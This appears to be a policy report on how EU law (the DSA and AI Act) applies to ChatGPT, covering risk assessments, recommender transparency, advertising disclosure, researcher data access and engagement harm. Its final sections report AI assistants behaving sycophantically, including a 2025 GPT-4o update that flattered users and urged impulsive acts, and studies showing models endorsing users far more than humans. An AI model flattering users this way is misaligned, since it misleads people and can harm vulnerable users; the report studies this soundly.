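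Only OpenAI has the data to produce a proper European estimate. Article 34 requires providers to consider regional and linguistic differences, so OpenAI's assessment should include such an estimate, with error rates for the main languages.

### Whether OpenAI must assess chat without search

Much of the risk to people in distress arises in ordinary chat, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. If the regulation covered only its search function, OpenAI might assess how ChatGPT uses web results to answer questions about medicines but leave out conversations in which users describe feeling hopeless.

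The case for including ordinary chat depends on the phrase "related systems" in Article 34(1), which Vermeulen and Lemoine think could cover the chat function. The European Commission used similar words in August, when it said designation gave it the power to investigate the functionalities behind each service and "where applicable, any related system".

OpenAI could reply that the words must have a limit, or the DSA would cover every product that a designated company connects to its search engine. A recommender is related to a social network because it decides what the network's users see, whereas a chat without a search contributes nothing to the search results. Snapchat's private messaging fell outside its designation, which also suggests that a popular function can stay outside even if it shares an app and a login with a regulated one.

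The dispute is easier to judge if we consider the model separately from the chat function. The model writes ChatGPT's search answers, so it is hard to deny that it is at least a related system. That fits what the Commission said in October 2025 about models integrated into designated services. Recital 118 of the AI Act also states that models embedded in a very large search engine are subject to the DSA's rules on risk management. OpenAI should therefore have to assess how the model was trained and how it tends to respond to vulnerable people, at least where those tendencies can affect search answers.

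That would cover much of the risk indirectly, because a model that flatters users in ordinary chat is likely to flatter them when it searches too. It would not clearly cover features that mainly shape long conversations, such as memory, voice or a chosen personality. PPC Land notes that the boundary between the assistant, its search, its memory and its advertising is not fixed. Memory seems to be covered when it influences which sources ChatGPT selects, but the argument for covering it is weaker when it only helps ChatGPT recall a user's divorce.

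OpenAI has not yet had to take a public position on what its systemic risk assessment will cover. The first one is due by January 2027, so nobody can say in December 2026 how broad it will be. Services that carried out their first assessments in 2023 did not publish them until late 2024, and a similar delay would keep OpenAI's from the public until 2028. A narrow assessment would carry some legal risk, since the Commission fined Temu for what its assessment had failed to examine.

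### The other "systemic risk" in the AI Act

The AI Act defines systemic risk differently, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on matters such as health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation, originally 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

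The DSA's duties therefore depend on how many people use a service, while the AI Act's depend mainly on what a model can do. Suppose a company sells a very capable model only to a few hundred laboratories and software firms, and the model could help an attacker design a pathogen. The AI Act requires the company to assess and reduce that risk, but the DSA does not, because no very large platform or search engine is involved.

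Suppose a search engine with 60 million monthly EU users adds a small model that often gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote. The model is far below the threshold for high-impact capabilities, so the AI Act's systemic-risk duties do not apply. But the DSA requires the search engine to assess the effect on elections, and the risk is more serious because the same error reaches so many voters.

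ChatGPT can come under both the DSA and the AI Act, because OpenAI's most advanced models serve a very large number of people. To avoid duplication, Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a provider has met the Act's corresponding duties if the DSA's rules already cover its embedded model, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This makes the dispute over related systems more important, because if OpenAI could leave ordinary chat out of its DSA assessment, it should not be able to use that assessment to show that it had dealt with chat's risks under the AI Act.

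A companion app with three million EU users and a small model has no systemic-risk duties under either the DSA or the AI Act. It has too few users to meet the DSA's threshold, and its model is too weak to meet the AI Act's. This is true even if its users are more likely than ChatGPT's to come to depend on it.

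## Explaining personalised answers and disclosing advertising

Besides systemic-risk assessments, which cover a whole service, the DSA has rules for individual users, who may want to know why a service recommended something, how to switch off personalisation and who paid for an advertisement. These rules are designed for services that rank separate items and place paid items among them. An assistant's answer, however, is continuous prose, and much of its personalisation comes from the user's own words.

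### What counts as a recommendation

Article 3(s) of the DSA defines a recommender system as any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest specific information to users or determine its order or prominence, including in the results of a user's search. The definition does not require personalisation, so a shop that shows every visitor its bestsellers first is also recommending them.

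Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance and describe any options for changing the parameters. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option not based on profiling for each recommender system.

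Article 27 mentions only online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not clearly impose this duty. Article 38 does cover search engines, but the definition of a recommender system refers to systems "used by an online platform". If that definition is read literally, a search engine could never have a recommender system, and Article 38's inclusion of search engines would be pointless. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took the more sensible view that search engines may also use recommender systems when they propose results.

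The EU's older Platform-to-Business Regulation, in force since 2020, partly fills the gap left by Article 27. Pinsent Masons' *Recommender systems* compares the two. As adopted, the regulation also required search engines to publish their main ranking parameters. But legislators wrote it for businesses that depend on their ranking, so it offers limited help to a user who wonders why an assistant gave her a particular answer.

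### The stages of one answer

Suppose a woman in Ghent once told a general-purpose AI assistant about her knee surgery. Now, with its search and memory switched on, she asks it whether cushioned running shoes are worth the money.

The software first turns her question into search queries, and it may add the knee surgery from memory. This step is part of the recommender system because the assistant cannot cite a page that the search did not find, even though the step suggests nothing to her, since she may never see the queries. The most useful disclosure would show her the queries and mark any words taken from memory.

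The search returns more pages than the model will read. Olaizola Rosenblat describes an algorithm that selects which sources to fetch, draw on and cite. This is the clearest case of prioritising in the process. The selection determines what the user sees, though a provider could object that she never sees most of these pages. A statement in the style of Article 27 would work well here. It could explain how much relevance, date and location matter, and whether a commercial agreement with the provider improves a publisher's chance of selection.

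Synthesis, the stage at which the model writes the answer, is much harder to classify. A reply that compares three shoes and favours one is suggesting specific information in the ordinary sense of "suggesting". But if the reply explains how foam absorbs impact, treating the order of its sentences as a ranking would make all generated prose a recommendation. The provider also has no list of weighted criteria to publish, because the model's preferences emerge from training. It could instead publish the rules it has set for comparing products, and test how often the favoured shoe changes when the model receives the same sources in a different order.

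Citations are easier to explain, because links are separate items with an order and a prominence. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. Users have a more basic need to know whether the linked page supports the sentence beside it. In the Munich case, it did not. An assistant could mark which sentences are based on a page it retrieved and which come from the model alone.

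Memory can also affect the wording. A shorter or gentler reply does not suggest or prioritise anything, but leaving out thin-soled shoes because of the user's knee surgery does. From a single reply, she can't distinguish these effects from each other or from sycophancy, which is a general effect of training. The software has a record of which stored notes it gave the model, so it could show her those notes and offer to answer again without them.

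### An option without profiling

Article 38 uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Profiling is automated processing that uses personal data "to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as health, interests, behaviour or economic situation. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's use of memory across sessions should count as profiling. If so, letting users switch memory off and open a temporary chat, which neither uses nor updates memory, could provide the option that Article 38 requires.

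Her argument is strong where software has drawn conclusions from past chats, because the EDPB's draft treats analysing people's behaviour to predict their preferences as profiling. It is weaker for a note the user dictated, such as "use metric units", because storing a stated preference involves very little evaluation. A provider that didn't want to argue over each note could switch off both kinds of note.

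Under the final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), services should present the options with and without profiling equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling and honour their choice. While the option without profiling is on, services should not collect data to profile the user. A memory switch that keeps its setting fits this better than a temporary chat, which the user has to select each time. But switching memory off would also have to stop the software from compiling notes in the background for use when memory is switched back on.

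According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EDPB Issues First Guidelines on the Interplay Between the Digital Services Act* (2025), the EDPB's draft guidelines ruled out profiling-based recommendations before the user opts in. On that reading, an assistant could not let memory influence its choice of sources by default. Meta objected during the consultation that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires platforms to present the profiling and non-profiling options equally, or bans them from collecting data for profiling while the non-profiling option is active. The EDPB kept its position on both points but clarified that the second concerns profiling for recommendations (EDPB, 2026). The guidelines do not bind courts, but the authorities that enforce the GDPR wrote them.

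None of this solves the problem that Olaizola Rosenblat considers hardest. Even with memory off, ChatGPT bases each answer on the whole conversation so far. A user may reveal her job, health, location, politics or mood in one session, and the assistant uses that information in its next reply. Olaizola Rosenblat concludes that it isn't clear how an option without profiling would apply to a conversational system at all.

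OpenAI could reply that using what someone has just typed is not profiling. A person who enters "running shoes after knee surgery" into a search engine also reveals something about her health, but few people would say that the engine profiled her by returning relevant pages. This argument is convincing for facts that the user includes in her question, but much less so for inferences. If the assistant concludes from several bleak messages that she is depressed, and chooses different sources as a result, it has used personal data to evaluate her health, and the GDPR's definition of profiling does not depend on how long that takes.

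A narrower reply is that Article 38 applies only to a service's recommender systems. OpenAI could let the model use the whole conversation when it writes, but keep personal details out of the search. If the user then asks "are there cheaper ones?", the software needs the earlier messages to interpret "ones" as shoes. It does not need the information about her knee surgery, which she can mention again if she wants it taken into account.

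A workable version of the option would let facts in the current request influence which sources the assistant selects, but not inferences about the user or personal details from earlier messages. The software would sometimes fail to separate the subject of a request from the person making it. Banning all context would be worse, because hardly anyone would choose an assistant that forgot the previous question.

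### What a behaviour document lets outsiders check

Providers of AI assistants already publish descriptions of how their models should behave, which social networks mostly lack. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five broad values, including honesty and human agency, and cut much of its detailed guidance on style.

Such a document covers how the model uses the material it has gathered, which is the part of an answer that ranking parameters explain worst. Outsiders can test specific rules, for example by asking Gemini for arguments that the moon landing was fake and comparing the reply with Google's published rule for that question. Broad values are harder to test, since two reasonable people may disagree about whether a reply respected the user's agency. The reorganised Model Spec may guide a capable model better than a long list of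 rules would, but it is probably less useful for finding violations.

A statement of ranking parameters describes how a system works, while a behaviour document such as OpenAI's Model Spec describes how a model is intended to behave. A platform breaks the law if its statement under Article 27 of the DSA is wrong. The DSA imposes no direct penalty when training fails to make a model follow the Model Spec, and OpenAI can rewrite that document whenever it likes.

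The Model Spec also does not explain why ChatGPT cited one newspaper and not another. A list of ranking criteria would help explain this, but only in general terms, because Article 27 does not require exact weights. As of October 2026, OpenAI's DSA page did not explain how ChatGPT selects its sources.

Outsiders can check some claims about sources by experiment. If a provider states that a user's politics do not affect which newspapers its assistant cites, a tester could ask the same question 50 times from an account whose memory records support for the Greens, and 50 times from an account with no memory. If one newspaper appeared in 30 of the first set and 15 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred such tests. But the provider has to make a specific claim before anyone can test it, and at present neither Article 27 nor the Model Spec clearly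 obliges OpenAI to make this one.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. On 24 August it extended them to 31 European countries, bringing the total to 40 markets (Hajdari, 2026, *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week*). A week later, on the day the Commission designated ChatGPT, the company opened self-service ad buying in Europe and announced that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion (OpenAI, 2026, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*).

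The advertisements appear as labelled cards below a reply. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that only users on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see them. The company does not show them to users it identifies as under 18, an identification based partly on a model that estimates age from how people use the service. Temporary chats have no advertisements. Free users can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages and lose some features.

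OpenAI's system chooses advertisements based on the current conversation, the advertisement and its landing page, and information from the advertiser about when the advertisement is relevant. If several advertisements qualify, the advertisers' bids also count. When personalisation is on, the system can also use past chats and memory, but OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* reports that the company plans to ask Europeans for consent first, and that those who decline will see advertisements based on the live session and their approximate location.

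OpenAI states that advertisements run on separate systems from the model and do not influence its answers. Testers could compare accounts with and without advertisements, but they would miss a change that affected every account, such as training that made the model slightly more likely to discuss products. A label on an advertisement card also does not reveal whether payment affected the answer itself. This limitation matters more once an agent can make the purchase.

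### Sensitive data and the missing rule

Article 26 of the DSA requires online platforms to label advertisements, identify who paid for them and tell each user the main parameters used to decide who sees them. It also bans advertisements based on profiling that uses special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The ban applies even if the user has consented.

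This ban applies to online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, as TNW's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* points out. The GDPR still applies, but it allows a company to use such data with the person's explicit consent. A social network that embeds an assistant therefore faces a stricter rule than the provider of a standalone assistant, although people may confide more in the standalone one. MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026) reports that Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, has asked whether EU rules can prevent advertising based on sensitive information that people share with AI.

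OpenAI's own policy currently bars political advertising and advertisements near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. This may protect users well, but OpenAI can change the policy. It also depends on software to recognise sensitive conversations, which can be hard because people often describe a health problem without naming it.

Even if Article 26 applied, OpenAI could argue that its European advertisements are contextual and involve no profiling. The DSA's recitals distinguish contextual advertising from other kinds. The distinction is clear on a newspaper's website, where an advertisement for walking boots beside an article about the Alps is shown to every reader. In a chat, the user writes the context herself, and it is often about her. When a system processes the information that she is recovering from an operation and lives alone, and predicts from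 this what she might buy, it comes close to the GDPR's definition of profiling, even if it keeps none of this information afterwards. As well as extending the ban to search engines, the law would therefore have to make clear that an advertisement selected from a user's account of her own life can be based on profiling.

### The advertisement repository and "context hints"

Article 39 does apply to search engines. From January 2027, OpenAI must maintain a public repository of the advertisements it shows in the EU and keep each entry for a year after the advertisement last runs. Each entry must include the advertisement's content, who paid for it, when it ran and how many people it reached. The entry must also include whether the advertiser meant the advertisement for "one or more particular groups of recipients" and, if so, the main parameters used for that purpose.

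OpenAI could point out that the DSA defines an advertisement as something that "an online platform" presents. That argument would fail for the same reason as the one about recommender systems, because it would leave Article 39 with nothing to require of search engines.

The more serious dispute is about context hints, the phrases advertisers write to describe when their advertisements are relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish them with each advertisement. The public could then see whether a company can ask to show advertisements to people who describe health symptoms or relationship trouble. She expects OpenAI to object that Article 39 covers groups of people, whereas the hints describe conversations.

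OpenAI's instructions to advertisers give it some support. The November 2026 version of *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* says that hints are not "exact-match keywords or targeting rules" and do not guarantee that an advertisement will appear in particular conversations or to particular audiences. OpenAI also lists hints separately from "targeting selections". It has introduced targeting by location and by custom audience, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026), and both plainly belong in the repository.

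But the same instructions weaken OpenAI's case. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT*, told advertisers to describe relevant "conversations, topics, or keywords". The November version invites them to describe what they offer, "who it helps" or when it may be useful, and its example hint, for shoes suited to "beginners training for their first 5K", describes a group of people. It does not matter much that hints guarantee nothing, because Article 39 depends on whom the advertiser intended to reach, and location targeting can also reach the wrong people.

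OpenAI has a better argument about hints that describe only a subject, such as "repairing cast-iron pans". Anyone might ask about that, so the people who do are hardly a particular group. Advertisers could also complain that publishing their hints would reveal their marketing research to competitors. But one campaign can contain up to 10,000 sets of advertisements, each with its own hints, so separating hints about people from hints about subjects would be a lot of work. Publishing all of them would be simpler, and it would prevent advertisers from disguising a description of a person as a description of a subject.

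Even full publication would show only what advertisers asked for. A company selling sleeping aids might ask to reach "people who lie awake worrying about money", and the repository would not show whether the system placed the advertisement in conversations about mild insomnia or about despair. OpenAI could add the broad topics of the conversations in which each advertisement appeared. To protect privacy, it could leave out topics with too few users. Article 39 does not clearly require this disclosure, but doing so would let outsiders check the company's promise about sensitive topics.

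Under Article 39, the Commission can issue guidelines on the repository, and Olaizola Rosenblat has urged it to specify in them that hints count as parameters. The Commission does not appear to have published any guidelines by early December 2026, so OpenAI may have to design its repository before it knows whether hints count.

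## Giving researchers access to conversation data

Risk assessments and the advertisement repository contain only what the provider reports about itself. Article 40 of the DSA gives outside researchers a way to check this information if they are studying systemic risks in the EU or the measures meant to reduce them. It applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so it will cover ChatGPT but not smaller companion apps.

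### Two routes to a company's data

Article 40(12) covers data that is "publicly accessible" in a service's online interface, such as posts and view counts. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must respond without undue delay and provide real-time data where technically possible. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers do not need a university post, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and take only what the research needs.

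Article 40(4) covers data that a company holds but does not publish. Only "vetted" researchers can use this route, and they must also belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025. Its examples of data researchers can request include records of what individual users saw, results from tests of new features and logs of changes to moderation systems. The regulation does not mention conversations with an AI assistant, but it presents the list as current examples that may change.

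Researchers start a vetted request by applying on an online portal. They can apply to the regulator in their own country or the one where the company is established, but the regulator where the company is established always makes the decision. For ChatGPT, that is Coimisiún na Meán in Ireland. The application must describe the data, explain why the research needs it, and set out the risks to users and the safeguards.

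The regulator then has 80 working days, or longer in justified cases, either to refuse and explain why or to send the company a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information. Commercial sensitivity may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. A company that still disagrees can propose up to 40 working days of mediation at its own expense, but the regulator does not have to take part.

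The procedure has been hard to use. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request failed five of the seven criteria. They could not prove their status as researchers because their documents were not in a language the Irish regulator accepts. They advise colleagues to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

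Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Bruns also reports that, on the public route, X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three quarters.

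### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

The closest precedent for an assistant is a data request about Google's AI Overviews. In the first week of the new rules, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the overview. It fears that publishers of reliable information will lose the traffic that pays for their work.

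AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* shows why the organisation wanted internal data. Google had said it would not show overviews for news or political topics. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily obtained several that named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor, although he had left office. Later tests produced fewer political overviews, but AlgorithmWatch could not tell whether Google was responding to its complaint to the German regulator or had changed the system for another reason. Although such tests can find false statements, they cannot measure how often other people click.

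Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access. That appears premature, since AlgorithmWatch describes only a request, and later that month Weller knew of no approvals. AlgorithmWatch filed the request with the German regulator, which can only give an initial assessment because Google's EU base is in Ireland.

This is also a relatively easy request to grant, because Google could answer it with totals, without showing anyone individual searches. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT users open the pages it cites, but these totals would not show how ChatGPT responds to people who confide in it.

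### Why so little of an assistant's data is public

In October 2025, AlgorithmWatch and its partners asked six large platforms for regular lists of their most-viewed content in each EU country. A similar list for ChatGPT would not be meaningful, because almost every reply has only one reader. ChatGPT's public material is mainly the custom GPT catalogue and conversations that users have linked to elsewhere. Those are a poor sample of ChatGPT conversations, because people tend to share replies that are funny or shocking.

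A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's replies are publicly accessible because anyone can open an account and ask a question. Daphne Keller gives this some support in *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), arguing that a login open to everyone should not by itself put posts out of researchers' reach. She also notes that the Commission treated X's contractual ban on scraping (automated data collection) as a likely breach of Article 40(12). By analogy, researchers could claim a right to send ChatGPT thousands of automated test questions even if OpenAI's terms forbid it.

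The analogy is imperfect because Keller is discussing posts that already exist. But a right to run tests would still be valuable, and it would not expose other users' conversations. Those conversations are private under any reading of Article 40(12), so researchers who want to study them need vetted access.

### Why removing names is not enough

People tell assistants things they would not post publicly, including details about relatives and colleagues who have never used the service. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found identifying details in about 48% of the translation requests it studied. People often paste whole letters or emails into such requests.

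Deleting names and addresses helps, but the remaining facts can still identify someone, and a long conversation about a divorce may contain dozens of them. About 450 million people live in the EU. If someone's occupation, illness, home district and family situation are each shared by one person in a hundred, only four or five people would be expected to match all four. Such facts are not independent, so the number could be higher or lower.

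Search data raises a milder version of this problem. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with competitors, and the Commission's method for anonymising that data filters queries by their length and by the names or other entities they contain. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* calls this a meaningful improvement on the previous method but finds that vulnerabilities remain. A length filter would be of little use for conversations, because researchers may most need to study the longest ones.

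### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

An American court has already weighed users' privacy against the need for conversation data. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to give them 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with their infringement claims. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

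OpenAI had offered to search the sample and give the New York Times only the conversations that might contain the newspaper's text, along with summary data on how people used ChatGPT. The newspaper refused, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI must turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to New York Times*. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order.

The court accepted that conversations without the publishers' content could still matter, because OpenAI relies on fair use, an American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards Wang considered sufficient: a sample of 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties can use the material. Stein added that no case law required her to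 choose the least burdensome option.

European researchers can take only limited encouragement from the order. Article 40 requires access to be necessary and proportionate, so a regulator would probably ask why a narrower search was not enough. The publishers also needed evidence for a lawsuit, whereas researchers must publish their results. But the order makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it cannot draw and de-identify a large sample.

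Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data. Keeping data for less time would protect users better than any later safeguard, but it would leave researchers less to study, particularly if harm develops over months.

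### Four ways to study private conversations

Researchers can open test accounts and send scripted messages, as Ofcom planned to do with Grok. They can change one detail of a script to measure its effect, and run as many tests as their budget allows. But the scripts contain what researchers imagine users say, and the results do not show how often users say such things.

Donated conversations come from real users. The largest well-known collection, WildChat (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), contains about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 people, who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting their conversations be published. They used a chatbot on Hugging Face, a website popular with software developers, and didn't need an account. This probably skewed the sample towards technical users and people who wanted anonymity. Automated detectors classed more than a tenth of the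 users' messages as toxic. The chatbot also lacked ChatGPT's memory feature. Researchers could instead ask ChatGPT users to donate their exported histories, but people might leave out the conversations that embarrass them most.

A provider can also analyse conversations itself and release only the patterns. Anthropic's system Clio (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to summarise each conversation without private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. On synthetic conversations whose topics the team already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It can find problems that nobody thought to look for, but it may miss rare ones because it discards groups with too few users. Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations with its assistant, Claude. Coding was the most common use, so the results offer little evidence about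 companion apps. Outsiders also have to trust the provider's choice of questions, which helps explain why an opponent in court would refuse summary data.

A secure room is a physical place or remote system where researchers can analyse real records but cannot take copies away. The delegated act requires the operator to give each researcher an individual login, restrict access to the approved data, keep logs and provide enough computing power. Of the four methods, only the secure room lets outsiders study a representative sample of a provider's real conversations. But it covers only what the provider has kept, and other scientists cannot easily check the findings. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that such sensitive research may need new forms of peer review.

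| Method | Effect of changing one message | How common a problem is | Months of one user's history | Can other researchers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | Yes | No | Only simulated | Yes, until the model changes |
| Donated conversations | No | Only among donors | If donors export it | Yes, if the data is published |
| Provider's aggregate analysis | No | Yes, unless it is rare | Possibly | No |
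| Secure room | No | Yes | If the provider kept it | Only with new approval |

### An example of a workable request

Suppose a university team wants to know whether ChatGPT becomes less likely to direct suicidal users to outside help as a conversation gets longer. This concerns a risk to mental well-being, which Article 34 covers. The team would need these fields for each conversation:

- the month, language and model version
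- whether the user was probably a minor
- whether ChatGPT used memory or web search
- how many messages came before the first sign of suicidal planning, and before each later reply
- whether each later reply directed the user to help, did not, or gave dangerous information

It would not need names, account numbers, exact times or locations.

OpenAI may not have labelled its replies in this way and could object that the data does not exist, so the team should ask to run its own classifier on the text inside a secure room. The delegated act supports this, because a company cannot restrict standard analytical tools unless the regulator's request permits it.

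The sample can be small. If ChatGPT directed users to help in 90% of replies early in a conversation and 85% late in one, about 700 conversations for each stage would give the team a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Doing this in six languages would take 8,400 conversations, each from a different user, compared with the roughly 20 million covered by the New York Times order.

Clinicians would read 100 redacted extracts in each language to measure the classifier's errors, but they could not measure how many suicidal users OpenAI's detector had missed. If the missed cases made up 0.05% of the remaining conversations, clinicians who read 2,000 of those would find only about one. The team should therefore limit its conclusions to the cases the detector found.

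A second difficulty is that people in deeper distress may talk for longer, so a lower rate in long conversations would not prove that length was the cause. To help test the effect of length, the team could use scripted accounts to send the same worrying message after five exchanges and after a hundred, then compare the replies.

The application should exclude conversations that users have deleted and limit what leaves the room to tables in which every figure covers at least 20 people. It also needs a data protection impact assessment, a formal analysis of the risks to the people in the data. The Center for User Rights explains that researchers should assume a high risk when they process sensitive data extensively. Information about suicidal thoughts is sensitive because it is health data.

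OpenAI might also object that its designation covers search but not ordinary chat. The regulator could then use the web search field to approve only the conversations that included a search, while the wider question remains open. If the team applied on 4 January 2027, Coimisiún na Meán would normally have until about the end of April to decide, before any request from OpenAI for changes or mediation.

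## Whether assistants cause engagement harm as social media feeds are said to

Critics of social media argue that feeds harm people by keeping them scrolling, whatever the posts contain. Claimants and legislators now make a similar argument about AI assistants. The research behind this argument is recent and mostly covers weeks of use, not years.

### What engagement harm means

Engagement harm is harm attributed to design that prolongs or intensifies use, rather than to one item of content. A companion app that keeps a lonely user talking until three every morning can harm them through lost sleep and neglected friends, even if each reply is harmless. By contrast, an assistant's reply explaining how to hide an eating disorder is dangerous even if the user never comes back.

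Heavy use alone does not show harm. A student who spends six hours a day with an assistant before an exam may be glad to have done so. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on video games in which intensely involved players fared better than lonely people who played casually.

Clinical addiction is narrower still, since it involves losing control over an activity and continuing despite serious damage to health, work or relationships. Researchers studying chatbots rarely diagnose it. Fang and colleagues instead used questionnaires on "problematic use", meaning excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences, and on "emotional dependence", which covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. People can score above average on both without being ill.

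A claim of engagement harm holds only if the design increases use or attachment and that increase leaves people worse off. Most studies test only one of these conditions.

### The alleged mechanism in feeds

A feed typically ranks posts with a model trained on signs of what held people's attention, such as clicks, comments and viewing time. Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader might have stopped. Autoplay starts the next video before the viewer decides to watch it, and notifications bring people back after they leave.

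Lonely people are said to spend more time on social media, compare themselves with others there, feel lonelier and return for more. How much harm this social comparison does is disputed, partly because unhappiness may cause heavier use rather than result from it.

### How an assistant might keep people talking

Suppose a man asks a general assistant whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister. Training on users' approval tends to favour replies that take their side, so the assistant tells him his reaction was understandable. This is sycophancy if the facts he gave suggest otherwise. An assistant with a human-like persona also says it is glad he felt able to share this.

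With memory, the assistant can bring up the quarrel again next week. It may end its reply by offering to draft a message to the sister, which he has to ignore if he wants to stop. It also never tires of the subject and is available at two in the morning, when his friends are asleep.

Each step is plausible, but researchers have tested some much more than others. They have good evidence on sycophancy and some on persona and memory. None of the trials described below isolates the effect of follow-up offers or constant availability.

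### The GPT-4o update

The best evidence that training on approval can cause sycophancy is a flawed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

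OpenAI's checks before the launch had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI released the update. It changed the assistant's hidden instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

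This only partly supports the first link. OpenAI changed several things at once, and in neither statement did it give figures on whether people used ChatGPT more or came to harm. User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy in other models either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training to find where it emerges.

Ratings can mislead a developer, though. Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that, in rare cases, they undermined users' ability to make their own decisions. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that the affected users at first rated these conversations positively.

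### How sycophantic assistants are

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster every time, but the models on average sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

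Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers 102 models, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. All of them gave more reasons for what the user was considering than against it, with no trend over time. However, a Stanford study described by Gubailovsky in the Russian magazine TechInsider found that sycophancy had grown. Sycophancy can also rise and then fall across one company's models. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

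Providers can reduce sycophancy, but doing so can make a model too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, which failed between 26% and 64% of its sycophancy tests. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27.4% to 3.1%, but raised the share of tests that the model failed by being too cold from 0.9% to 15.5%.

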